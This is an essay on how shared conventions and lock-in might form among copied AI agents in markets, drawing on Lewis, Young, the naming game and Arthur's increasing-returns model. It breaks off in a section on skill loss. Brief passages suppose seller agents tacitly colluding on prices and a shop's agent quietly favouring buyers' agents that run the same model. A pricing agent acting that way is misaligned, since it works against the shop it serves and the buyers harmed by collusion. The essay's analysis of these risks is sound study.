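# Shared conventions among AI agents in markets, and human dependence on them

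## What AI agents in markets are, and the terms the argument uses

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over several steps. In a market, those actions are buying, selling, pricing, negotiating or trading for a person or a company. One example is Muse, which Meta introduced in September 2026. When a user asks for a pair of boots, Muse searches shops, fills a cart, enters the address and card details and places the order. Sellers also run agents to answer customers and quote prices. For decades, financial firms have used simpler programs to trade.

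Many of these agents are copies of a few models, so a market with a million agents may contain only a handful of different systems. The questions here are whether such populations develop shared conventions, or even a common culture, how people come to depend on them, and why that dependence might be hard to undo.

### One purchase, start to finish

Suppose someone needs a two-person tent by Friday, will pay up to $200, and gives the job to a shopping agent. The agent searches, compares what it finds and picks a shop. Agents then deal with the shop in different ways. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count of agent orders over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, separates agents that click through a shop's ordinary web pages, as Muse and xAI's Grok do, from agents that check out through a protocol. A protocol is a published set of rules for the messages two programs exchange.

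The protocol route is easier to follow because its designers have written down the steps. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Shopify developed with Google, the tent shop publishes a profile at a fixed address on its website. The profile lists what the shop supports, including checkout, delivery options, loyalty points and ways to pay. The agent sends a link to its own profile with its request, and the shop's system works out what both support and replies with the result. Shopify calls this negotiation, though it settles features and payment methods, not the price. The agent then tries to supply any missing information. If the shop needs the buyer to act personally, the agent passes on a link that lets the buyer continue from where the agent stopped. Otherwise, the agent completes the order.

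Haggling requires an agent on the seller's side. The shop's agent might have instructions to clear last year's tents for no less than $150 each. The buyer's agent opens at $130, and after a few offers they agree on $165. A person would do this with one shop, perhaps two. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that computing power rather than time limits an agent, so it can bargain with many sellers at once, start months early and keep bargaining.

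*Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, which introduces a payment standard that Google Cloud announced, starts from the fact that existing payment systems assume a human clicks "buy". When an agent buys instead, the shop cannot tell whether the user authorised the purchase or whether the request matches what the user wanted, and it is unclear who is responsible for a mistake. The technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed permissions. One mandate proves to the shop that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods. Another proves to the payment processor, and to whoever holds the card details, that the agent may pay for that basket.

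In the protocol's direct mode, the user sees the final basket and approves it. In its autonomous mode, the user signs a set of limits beforehand (a two-person tent, under $200, by Friday), the agent signs the final basket with its own key, and the other parties check the basket against the limits. The buyer may not see the tent until it arrives. The consent screen must run on ordinary deterministic code, with no language model involved.

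### What it means that agents are copies

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while the model runs. To get another agent, an operator starts another instance from the same weights. Each running instance is called a copy. Training is very expensive but happens once, and a further copy costs only the computing it uses, which is why Shahidi and colleagues expect the supply of agents to be almost unlimited.

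Copies differ in the instructions, memory and tools their operators give them. They also differ by chance, since most models choose their words partly at random. The tent shop's agent and the customer's agent could be the same model with opposite instructions. Brand names are a poor guide to whether two agents are copies, because some firms that sell agents, including Sierra and Decagon, customise models that other companies trained. A firm may also train a model further on its own data, which changes the weights and makes the result a close relative rather than a copy.

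When the maker replaces the model behind a service, every agent that relies on the service changes too, except those whose operators have arranged to stay on the older version. A human workforce doesn't change all at once like this. If a retailer hires a thousand buyers, they bring different upbringings and work histories, and what one learns reaches the others slowly, through conversation and training courses. Hadfield and Koh (2025) make this comparison from the firm's side in *An Economy of AI Agents*, noting that an improvement to one agent can be passed directly to all of them.

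Hadfield and Koh warn that copied agents may make correlated errors, which do not cancel out in the aggregate. If *n* buyers each misjudge a product's value with variance σ², and any two of their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). With ten thousand buyers whose errors are independent (ρ = 0), the typical error of the average is a hundredth of one buyer's. If ρ is 0.25, a figure chosen only for illustration, it stays above half of one buyer's typical error however many buyers there are.

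Agents from three companies placed about nine in ten of the agent orders on Forter's network of merchants in the week of 23 to 29 November 2026. Muse placed 53%, Grok 19%, and OpenAI's two shopping agents 20% between them. These figures cover one network and count orders by product, and a single product can run on more than one model, so they give only a rough idea of how many agents share weights.

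### Acting alike, with and without a convention

A convention is a pattern that each member of a group follows because it expects the others to, even though another pattern would have worked as well or nearly as well. A well-known example is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. The file could have had any name, but the convention works because sites and visitors use the same one. Shahidi and colleagues expect similar conventions to develop around shopping agents.

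A norm is a shared rule whose breach brings disapproval or punishment. If sellers' agents began refusing to deal with any buyer's agent that had accepted a price and then backed out, keeping to an accepted price would be a norm among them. Culture is broader than a norm and slower to change. It is a set of practices and beliefs that a population passes on and that outlasts its individual members. Trading-floor hand signals, for example, outlived the traders who first used them. The equivalent among agents might be a style of haggling that new agents learn from shared notes and keep using after every agent that started it has shut down.

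Correlated behaviour is similar action with a common cause, such as a shared model, and it requires no interaction. Ten thousand copies of a model, each looking for a tent, may all choose the same brand because training gave them the same preference. They have not agreed on anything and need not know that the others exist. An observer with only the sales figures could not distinguish this from a convention. One way to tell the two apart is to change what the other agents do. An agent that follows a convention has a reason to switch when the others switch, while an agent whose choice comes from its weights alone will carry on as before. Persistence is weak evidence of culture, since a habit in the weights appears in every new copy without anyone passing it on.

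Collective bias is a group's tendency to settle on one option more often than its members' separate first choices would predict. Critical mass is the share of members who must hold firmly to an alternative for the whole group to change its convention. Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. It could arise from a convention or from plain correlation between copies.

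### Why people adopt them

The economic case for agents starts with Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using a market are central to why firms take the shape they do. These transaction costs include finding out prices, agreeing terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side delivers. Much of this is human labour, and Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could do it very cheaply. In their example, people want the gas grill and get no pleasure from watching an agent compile a price list. They will therefore delegate to an agent that decides better than they would, but also to one that decides about as well, or even worse, if it saves them enough effort. So widespread delegation does not prove that agents are good at the job.

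By making it easier to deal, agents also make some things worth attempting that were not before, such as collecting thirty quotes for a small repair. But the gains are not guaranteed. Agents that can write job applications with little effort can overwhelm employers with them. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making search easier, but it largely failed to. Hadfield and Koh raise another problem, which is directly relevant to copies. No one can spell out all their preferences to an agent, so agents will buy some wrong things. In a large market, these errors do little harm to prices if they are independent and average out to zero. If the agents err in the same direction, for instance by favouring one marketplace, prices can stop reflecting what people want.

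### How far agents take part in late 2026

Almost every published figure on AI and shopping mixes up, or invites the reader to mix up, agents that advise and agents that transact.

Shoppers commonly use AI for advice. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported that traffic from AI services to American retail sites was 91% higher on 30 November than on Cyber Monday a year earlier. Those visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase, compared with 17% more likely the year before. Part of that gap is probably because shoppers who have already discussed a purchase with a chatbot are closer to buying when they reach the site. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them.

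Orders that agents place themselves are still very rare. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, put them at about one order in 6,150. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, citing the New York Times, reported that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe had processed $40 billion in total payments in the same period of 2025, so agents handled roughly one dollar in 2,000. On Forter's network, agent orders in Cyber Week were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, but the increase was that large only because the 2025 level was close to zero.

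Some published estimates are much larger. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) put "AI-driven commerce" at roughly 3% of American online sales in 2026 and projected 15% by 2030. Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week* (2026) reported a forecast that AI agents would influence one in five Cyber Week purchases. These measures are broad enough to include sales where a person did the buying, so they belong with the figures on advice.

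Public counts of this kind are scarce for pricing and trading, where delegation to software is much older. Hadfield and Koh write that algorithms already set prices on digital platforms. Automated trading probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Those programs were far simpler than agents that run on language models, so they show how much people will hand over to software but not how the newer agents behave.

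### An agent economy that nobody designed

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent economies by whether they emerge on their own as people adopt agents or are built on purpose. It also classifies them by how permeable they are, meaning how much events inside them affect the human economy and the reverse. In one example of what a designer might build, two assistants try to make the same holiday booking. One gives way and is compensated in a currency made for agents, which it then spends on something its user cares about more. Such a currency would also partly insulate everyone else's money from fast trading among agents.

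Tomašev and colleagues expect an economy that is, by default, both emergent and permeable, where something like the flash crash could spill over into ordinary life. Forter's data fit that expectation. In the week of 7 September 2026, 15% of agent orders went through shops' ordinary web pages, which are built for people, and the rest went through protocols. By the week of 23 November, with Muse on the market, the web pages' share had risen to 80%. Tomašev and colleagues also note that no single actor controls how permeable the economy is, so anyone who wanted to seal it off later would need many others to cooperate.

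### Use, dependence and lock-in

A camping shop that lets an agent set its prices uses the agent, but doesn't depend on it if the owner could go back to pricing by hand about as well as before. Dependence is reliance so great that losing the AI system would leave a person, firm or market notably worse off than before adopting it, or unable to function. The comparison is with the time before adoption because losing any good tool leaves its user worse off than the day before. The shop becomes dependent if, say, the employee who knew the local market has left, or the owner is no longer good at setting prices. Losing an ability through lack of practice is called deskilling.

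Lock-in is a state that persists because leaving it is costly for each party alone, even if all would prefer another state. For example, every camping shop in town might want to return to human pricing, but the first to do so would react a day late to its rivals' discounts and lose customers. So they all keep their agents, including shops that still have a capable person on staff and could manage well if every shop lost its agents at once. A switching cost, the one-off cost of moving to another supplier or back to human work, can help sustain lock-in. Shahidi and colleagues see a risk of lock-in with "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers for use on its own premises. A bring-your-own agent, by contrast, takes its user's preferences from site to site.

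The worry about agents in markets is that agents will coordinate on shared ways of dealing, people will delegate more and more of their dealing to them, the alternatives will decay, and withdrawal will become hard. Any of these steps can fail to happen even if the others do. Copies of an agent might act alike without coordinating, and people could still come to depend on them. People might keep taking agents' advice but refuse to let them pay, as shoppers roughly did in late 2026. The alternatives might survive, since agents that click through ordinary web pages give shops a reason to maintain those pages. And an alternative that has decayed may be easy to rebuild, if the camping shop can find and train a new buyer in a month.

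## Theory of how conventions form, and what copying changes

### Conventions as answers to coordination problems

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), traced conventions to coordination problems, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose, the parties' interests mostly coincide, and more than one combination of choices would suit them. Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, had such a problem for about a decade, when local telephone calls cut off without warning after three minutes. The two people could resume their call only if one rang back while the other waited. Residents came to follow the rule that the original caller rang back. Having the other person ring, or the older of the two, would have worked almost as well.

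Under Lewis's first definition, a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. The last condition separates a convention from a habit. An Oberlin caller rang back because the other person was waiting, and would have waited if the other person had been ringing back. In a later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, Lewis also required that a different regularity could have served the same purpose, and that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

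Common knowledge is a demanding condition for software to meet, and some philosophers think it is too demanding even for people. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language would still be conventional because of their situation and its history, whatever they believe. This account suits AI agents because an observer can check whether an agent changes its behaviour when its partners change theirs, without first settling whether a language model has expectations.

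A convention can be bad for everyone who follows it. Lewis borrows Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag if they all take part or a rabbit each on their own. Once everyone hunts rabbits, nobody gains by hunting stag alone, so they all continue to eat less well than they could. A convention can also be bad for outsiders. In another of Lewis's examples, a few sellers dare not agree on prices, since that would be an illegal conspiracy, but they get into the habit of following one firm's price changes. This tacit collusion is a convention among the sellers at the buyers' expense.

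The parties' expectations can come from an agreement, a precedent or an option that stands out. The precedent need not be real. Suppose two people have heard a story, true or not, about friends who lost each other in the subway and met again at Charles Street. If the two then lose each other in the same way, both may go to Charles Street.

They can also put themselves in each other's place, working out what the other expects of them and what the other thinks they expect, though Lewis doubts that people often get past about four levels of this. Copies can predict each other more easily, because a copy that knows it is dealing with another copy under similar instructions can treat its own inclination as good evidence of the other's. The same options will also tend to stand out to both.

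### Why some conventions last longer

Markets are full of conventions because they save people from having to settle everything afresh. In *The Economics of Convention*, the economist Peyton Young (1996) gives the example of Australian railways, where New South Wales and Victoria long used different gauges and every train between Sydney and Melbourne had to switch. Lewis's account explains why a gauge persists once everyone uses it, but not which gauge a population will end up with.

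Young published a model of that process in 1993 and reviewed it, with later extensions, in *The Evolution of Social Norms* (2015). Players meet at random repeatedly, and none of them sees the whole population or tries to steer it. Before acting, a player looks at a random sample of what others did in recent periods and uses it to predict what others will do next. The player chooses the best reply to that prediction with probability 1 − ε, and chooses at random with a small probability ε, through a mistake, inattention or an experiment.

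A population like this usually keeps the same convention. Scattered errors die out because the next players' samples still favour that convention. On rare occasions, enough errors accumulate to change what the samples favour, and the population moves quickly to another convention. As ε gets smaller, the population spends almost all its time in whichever convention takes the most errors to dislodge.

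In *Social Coordination and Social Change* (1996) Young applies this to property in marriage. If the husband owns everything, he gets 5 and his wife gets 1. If she owns everything, the payoffs are reversed. Joint ownership gives each of them 3, and a couple who cannot agree get nothing. Where husbands own everything, a woman does better to hold out for joint ownership once the share of men who would accept it, *p*, is more than a quarter, since 3*p* then exceeds 1 − *p*. Where joint ownership is the rule, a man does better to demand sole ownership only if more than three-eighths of women would accept it. Joint ownership is therefore harder to upset and will last longer. Young warns against taking the result too literally, but the reason for it applies generally, because one side has little to lose by trying something else when a convention is lopsided.

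Durable conventions are not always the best ones. Suppose two hunters who hunt a stag together get 3 each, one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing, and one who hunts rabbits always gets 2. A hunter should hunt the stag only if more than two-thirds sure that the other will too. Hunting rabbits is safer, and in Young's model the safer convention prevails in the long run, even though both hunters would get more by hunting the stag together.

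How much a player can see of past demands also affects the share it gets. Young describes an experiment by Edoardo Gallo in which groups of six human buyers repeatedly divided 17 units with a programmed seller. In some groups, every buyer saw a sample of eight of the seller's past demands. In others, five of the six buyers saw only two. Buyers in the better-informed groups ended up asking for about 10% more. The model predicts this, because a buyer who sees only a few past demands will ask for less if a few of them are high. If AI agents behave the same way, an operator affects the customary price by deciding how much market history a shopping agent keeps.

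### The naming game

Young's players weigh payoffs. The naming game shows that a population can reach a convention with less. In the version that *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (2017) describes, every agent starts with an empty list of words for some object, and the same steps repeat:

1. Two agents meet at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker picks a word at random from its list and sends it. If the list is empty, it makes up a word.
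3. If the hearer has that word, the round is a success, and both delete every other word they have.
4. If the hearer lacks the word, the round is a failure, and the hearer adds it to its list.

Suppose three agents need a label for returned goods that a shop is selling again. Agent A makes up "renewed" and sends it to B, who adds it to its vocabulary. Agent C makes up "refurbished" and sends it to B, who now has both words. B then meets A and happens to pick "renewed". A has that word too, so both keep only "renewed", and only C still has "refurbished". In a large population, many words circulate at first, and then one takes over. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* stresses that this happens with agents dealing with only one partner at a time, without central control or selection of fitter agents.

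Whether a group settles on one convention or several depends partly on who can meet whom. Young recounts an experiment by Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli in which groups of 24 to 96 people tried to give the same name to a pictured face. When each person could meet only four neighbours on a ring, a typical group had split into five local conventions by the tenth round. One name had displaced all the others by round 24 when anyone could meet anyone. A market in which any agent can approach any shop is closer to the second arrangement.

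A minority of agents that never give way can overturn a settled population's convention. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) puts the critical mass in the naming game at about 10% of the population, or between 10% and 40% if some of the committed agents are less stubborn than others. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, found that above the threshold, the time to a new consensus grows with the logarithm of the population's size. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so a large market would effectively never switch.

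Evidence from people is less consistent. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) cites laboratory experiments that support a threshold of 25%, and field studies with estimates from 0.3% to 40%.

### When 45% of a market switches at once

Suppose agents in a market have an old convention for exchanging offers, which pays each party 2 when both follow it. A new one would pay each party 3. If the two sides use different conventions, the deal fails and both get 0. Let *p* be the share of an agent's partners that use the new convention. Using it pays 3*p* on average, and staying with the old one pays 2(1 − *p*). The agent gains by switching when 3*p* > 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 40%.

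Everyone would be better off under the new convention, but the first agent to try it earns almost nothing. If the agents are independent, the population has to wait until enough of them try it by chance at the same time. If each of 100 agents tries the new convention by mistake one time in forty, the probability that more than 40 do so at the same moment is about 1 in 10³⁸. With 20 agents, the probability that more than eight do is about one in two billion. Real populations can switch sooner, because a new convention can take over a small cluster of agents that deal mostly with each other and spread from there, though the agents still have to switch one at a time.

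Suppose that copies of a single model make up 45% of the market, and its maker releases an update that switches them to the new convention. Every other agent would now earn 1.35 by switching and 1.10 by staying. They need not all notice at once. An agent that looks at its last five partners will see three or more using the new convention about 41% of the time, and each agent that switches makes the others more likely to switch. Until the rest follow, the updated copies earn 1.35 instead of the 2 they used to earn, and the maker's customers bear that loss. The maker may not have intended any of this, since a change in how a model phrases an offer could be a side effect of training it for something else.

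Young's model assumes a population so large that no individual has much effect on it, except in villages and other small groups that a religious leader or elder can influence. The maker of an AI model can have that much influence in a market of any size. The important number is how many independent decisions determine the agents' behavior, and a later section gives a formula for it.

At a 35% market share, the same update would fail if the other agents compare payoffs, since they would get 1.05 from switching and 1.30 from staying. It could succeed if they behave more like players of the naming game, who drop a word as soon as another one works. Copies whose habit is in their weights are committed in the sense that game requires, and their 35% share is well above the 10% threshold.

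Copying can also hold a convention in place. If copies with a fixed habit of using the old convention make up 60% of the market, the new one can't get past 40%, even if every other agent switches to it. The whole market can't switch until the one company responsible for the copies changes them.

Three things could weaken the effect. Some operators stay on the older version of a model after an update. A product's market share is only a rough guide to a model's share, since one product can run on more than one model. Most importantly, some agents can tell who they are dealing with, whereas Young assumes that players cannot and so treat every partner as an average one. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, an agent and a shop compare profiles before they deal. An agent that can read which convention its partner supports can use the new one where it works and the old one elsewhere, so there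 is no threshold to cross. Agents that click through ordinary web pages do not get this information.

### Three routes to common behaviour

If ten thousand shopping agents all open with an offer 20% below the listed price, the habit could have formed in three ways. Shared training may have put it in the weights, so every copy starts with it. The agents may have adjusted to one another through interaction, as callers in Oberlin did. Or they may have read the same text, such as a memory store shared by agents on one platform, notes from earlier agents, or a web page about haggling. Like the Charles Street story, such text gives a precedent to agents that have never met.

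Shared training alone is not culture, because the population passes nothing on. Interaction produces a convention, which becomes culture only if newcomers learn it and continue it after the founders have left. Lewis gives an example of this too, in which four campers agree to look for firewood in different directions. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer who has replaced one of them never heard of it, but each man still searches in his own direction.

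Shared text is most clearly a convention when the agents wrote it themselves, because a note can reach agents that started running long after the agent that wrote it stopped. Text that a company wrote for its agents is more like a staff manual.

An experimenter who controls the agents could tell the routes apart with the following tests.

| Test | Shared training | Interaction | Shared text |
|---|---|---|---|
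| Run a fresh copy alone, with no memory or notes | It shows the pattern | It does not | It does not |
| Run several separate groups of the same copies | All show the same pattern | They may settle on different ones | Each group follows the text it has |
| Replace every agent at once with a fresh copy | The pattern survives | The pattern is lost, and another may form | The pattern survives if the text does |

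In Young's model, chance plays a large part in which convention forms, so groups that do not deal with each other can end up with different conventions even if they are otherwise alike. The test with separate groups relies on this result. Young's human example is medicine, where standard treatment for some conditions differs markedly between American regions with the same costs.

If every group settles on the same pattern, training may be only part of the explanation. Interaction can also create a collective bias by amplifying a leaning too weak to show in a single agent. To check for this, Ashery and colleagues compared what each group of language-model agents settled on with what the agents chose in the first round, before they had any memory.

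The routes can also combine. Developers train new models partly on text from the web, and agents now write some of that text. A way of haggling could begin in interaction between agents, appear in notes and published transcripts, and end up in the next model's weights. A fresh copy of that model would show the habit even in isolation, so the habit would seem to come from training alone. Only dated records of what earlier agents did would show that it began in interaction and that the population had passed it on.

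### Shulman and Hanson on copied minds

Well before language models could make purchases, two writers worked out what populations of copied minds might be like. Both had in mind whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology for scanning a human brain and running it as software. An emulation would think like the person scanned and could be copied cheaply.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. The owner could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best pupil as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would resist,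 so groups whose members accepted deletion would get more done. Copying would also drive wages down to the cost of the hardware, and then even a modest advantage would let one lineage outbid the others.

Shulman argued that a group could decide whether to trust a saved emulation by putting it through staged situations until its loyalties were clear. Every copy would then start with the same loyalties. Experience might later change those loyalties, so the group would replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work. Shulman thought such copies could staff a bureaucracy or police a treaty, and could keep agreements among themselves without a court.

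Hanson (2016) expected something milder in *The Age of Em*. He calls all the copies of one person a clan. In his scenario, clan members trust each other more than human relatives or identical twins do, so the clan borrows money, bears liability and bargains over wages as a unit. Competition is fierce, and most wages go to the thousand most productive clans. But clans also favour their own members, and Hanson thought other institutions would need strong policies against this nepotism.

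Shulman and Hanson disagree about how much shared values help agents coordinate. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. Copies that do different jobs adapt to those jobs and become less alike, and resetting them all to one state erases what each has learned. He argued that property, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains that Shulman credited to self-sacrifice, but granted that workers copied from one trained original would coordinate a bit better within their range of tasks. In another post on the blog, he compared clans of copies with the family clans that industrial societies had to weaken so that people could move and change jobs. He suggested that later societies would again give up some cooperation to stay flexible.

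According to a critical review on Econlib (2016), if employers can choose which few people to copy, they will pick humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and the resulting society would look quite unlike the one Hanson describes.

### Copies that work for different owners

Shulman had already applied the argument to artificial intelligence in general in a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. The part about resetting fits language models very well. Operators routinely start each conversation from the same weights and discard the instance at the end, and they don't have to find a willing model to do this. Behaviour can drift through memory and notes, but an operator can erase those.

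Agents can have stable dispositions without sharing aims, though. Members of Shulman's superorganism work for the group, whereas a language-model agent works for whoever wrote its instructions, so two copies haggling over the tent are still on opposite sides. Members of Hanson's clans trust each other enough to share money and liability, but copies that serve different owners share neither. Such copies can still predict each other, which should help them settle on a format for offers, where both gain from matching. It helps much less in agreeing on a price between $130 and $200, because each side can guess the other's approach equally well.

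Hanson's worry about nepotism applies better here than the claim about trust. A shop whose agent bargained less hard with buyers' agents running the same model would lose money on every such sale and might never notice. Experiments would be needed to show whether models do this. If a shop suspected its agent of doing so, it could switch to a model other than the one most of its customers use.

Selection also works differently for language models than for emulations. An emulation earns wages and pays for its own hardware, so earning more leads directly to more copies. Language models multiply when customers choose them and operators start more instances, which favours models that satisfy the people paying. The objection on Econlib has some force here, because makers deliberately train their models to follow instructions. The prediction of concentration has held up, and more strongly than Hanson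 expected, since three companies' agents placed most of the agent orders that Forter counted. The cause is probably the expense of training and the reach of companies like Meta more than competition over wages.

Hanson also expected newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly, even though their members start out identical. The nearest equivalent among language models is a set of agents at one firm that share a store of notes. A market full of copies could therefore contain many small cultures, along with habits that all the copies share. The agents and their operators would shape the local cultures, but only the maker could change the shared habits, by changing the weights. Unlike the leaders of a clan, the maker could do this without persuading the copies.

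## Theory of why dependence can become hard to reverse

The maker of a model can change all its copies with one update, but the people and firms that use those copies may find it much harder to stop depending on them. Theorists have offered four explanations: agents become more useful as more people adopt them, leaving costs too much, people lose the skills they would need to work without agents, and competitors overtake whoever leaves first. Some of the assumptions behind these explanations don't fit AI agents well.

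### Increasing returns

The economist Brian Arthur built the standard model of lock-in. He set it out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a working paper for IIASA, a research institute in Austria. A journal published the paper in 1989, after 14 rewrites.

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Customers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, so they cannot wait to see which technology wins. Half of them are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. Each customer's payoff also depends on *n*A and *n*B, the numbers of earlier customers who chose A and B.

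| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type customer | *a*R + *r n*A | *b*R + *r n*B |
| S-type customer | *a*S + *s n*A | *b*S + *s n*B |

The natural preferences mean that *a*R is larger than *b*R, and *b*S is larger than *a*S. The terms *r* and *s* are the amounts each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. When *r* and *s* are positive, the technology has increasing returns.

Suppose A and B are two shopping agents, and every new user of an agent gives shops more reason to adapt their checkouts to it. There are two types of customer. R-types value A at 9.5 more than B, S-types value B at 9.5 more than A, and each earlier adopter of an agent adds 1 to its value for both types. Customers pick their natural favourite until one agent has 10 more adopters than the other. If A gets that lead, S-types choose A too, because they gain 10 from its extra adopters and lose only 9.5 by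 giving up B. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow. If B gets the lead first, everyone chooses B from then on.

Before that point, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a running score of coin tosses, and takes 10 × 10 = 100 arrivals on average to reach 10 in either direction. So the chance order of about the first hundred customers settles the market for everyone after them. If 55% of customers naturally prefer A, the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives A an 88% chance of winning, which means the agent that fewer customers prefer still takes the whole market about one time in eight.

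None of this happens without increasing returns. If popularity doesn't affect how good a technology is, the two technologies end up with equal shares. If popularity makes a technology worse, as with hydroelectric power when good dam sites run out, customers move to the less popular one.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose all customers are alike, A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, and B is worth 8 plus 2 for each earlier adopter. The first customer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, so every later customer chooses it too. After 100 customers, A is worth 110 to the next one, while B would have been worth 208 if all 100 had chosen it. Yet each customer took the better option available at the time. A small subsidy for B would no longer help, because the next customer would need at least 102 to choose it.

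Arthur's model fits AI agents worst in its assumption that nobody owns or prices the technologies. If a company owned B and could see what it might become, it could pay the first customer a little over 2 to choose it. B would then be worth 10 to the second customer, the same as A, and after one more small payment, later customers would choose B without being paid. Companies often give new products away for this reason. But the owner has to act early, have the money and be right about the future. The model also fails if people keep two agents, or if the gains from popularity level off. Arthur showed that in the latter case both technologies can survive.

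Arthur thought a simpler history was more common, in which people adopt a technology for good reasons, other things adapt to it, and then conditions change. Arthur's examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. A market could come to rely on pricing agents in the same way if wholesalers started changing their prices every few minutes because their customers' software could keep up.

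### The dispute over QWERTY

Arthur's most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 to stop a typewriter's bars from jamming. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it, so people kept using it after jamming was no longer a problem. Arthur called it "manifestly inefficient for modern touch-typing" and cited a report that the Dvorak layout, invented in 1932, was 35% faster. The economic historian Paul David made the story well known among economists.

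In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, the US Navy experiments that favoured Dvorak were biased at best and fabricated at worst. In *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of the argument published in Reason, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the past influences the future, because some things are durable, but dispute the stronger claim that markets get stuck with choices that are no longer appropriate.

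In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) used probability theory and repeatable electronic searches to test claims about the QWERTY layout's origins and spread, and sided with David and Arthur. This does little to support the claim that typists lost out, because a layout can succeed by accident and still be about as good as its rivals.

The same objection applies to AI agents. If shops still let agents set their prices in ten years, the reason could be lock-in, or it could be that the agents set prices well. To show lock-in, someone would have to identify an alternative that the shops would prefer if they could all move to it.

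Even real lock-in can end if someone coordinates the switch. Railway gauges have increasing returns, as *Path Dependence* points out, yet American railways went from more than twenty incompatible gauges to one. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, attributes this change largely to the Union's victory in the Civil War.

### Switching costs

In Arthur's model, customers keep whatever they choose, whereas real customers can switch if they pay the cost. Suppose a camping retailer would be better off by $5,000 a year if it dropped its pricing agent and went back to human staff. At a discount rate of 10%, a permanent gain of $5,000 a year is worth $5,000 ÷ 0.10 = $50,000 today. If rebuilding the pricing team costs $60,000, the retailer keeps the agent even though it regrets adopting it. A more patient retailer with a discount rate of 5% would value the same gain at $100,000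 and switch back.

Leaving pays only when the yearly gain exceeds 6, because 6 ÷ 0.10 = 60. The supplier can therefore raise its yearly fee by almost 1 and keep the customer. If the agent and human staff had been equally good deals to begin with, the supplier could have raised the fee by almost 6.

Competition among suppliers only partly limits this. If moving to a rival's agent costs 10, the current supplier can charge only about 1 a year more than the rival for the same service. Suppliers may also compete for customers before they become dependent. A supplier that expects to overcharge a retailer by 6 a year can afford to spend up to 60 on winning its business, so an introductory discount may offset much of the later overcharge. But going back to human pricing still costs 60, however many suppliers there are, so a retailer that can easily switch between agents may still be unable to manage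 without one.

The cost of going back probably rises over time. Suppose it is 20 in the first year, when the old pricing staff still work elsewhere in the company, and rises by 10 a year as they leave or forget. The retailer can leave at a profit for three years, breaks even in the fourth and loses money by leaving from the fifth. If a fault in the agent took five years to show, the retailer would discover it too late to leave without a loss.

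A single retailer that stays because leaving would cost it 60 and gain it only 50 is making the right decision, given its current position. Liebowitz and Margolis's objection also applies, since an outsider who ordered the retailer to switch would only make it poorer. But suppose every camping retailer in the country wants to go back, and together they could fund a training course that cuts the cost to 40 each. Each would gain 10 if they all left together but lose 10 if it left alone. This is lock-in in the full sense, and a trade association might be able to end it.

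### Skill loss

In the retailer's case, going back gets harder because people lose a skill. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models this with two equations. *H* is human capability, from 0 to 1. *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, and *K* is the AI's capability on the same scale as *H*.

*dH/dt* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

*dD/dt* = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

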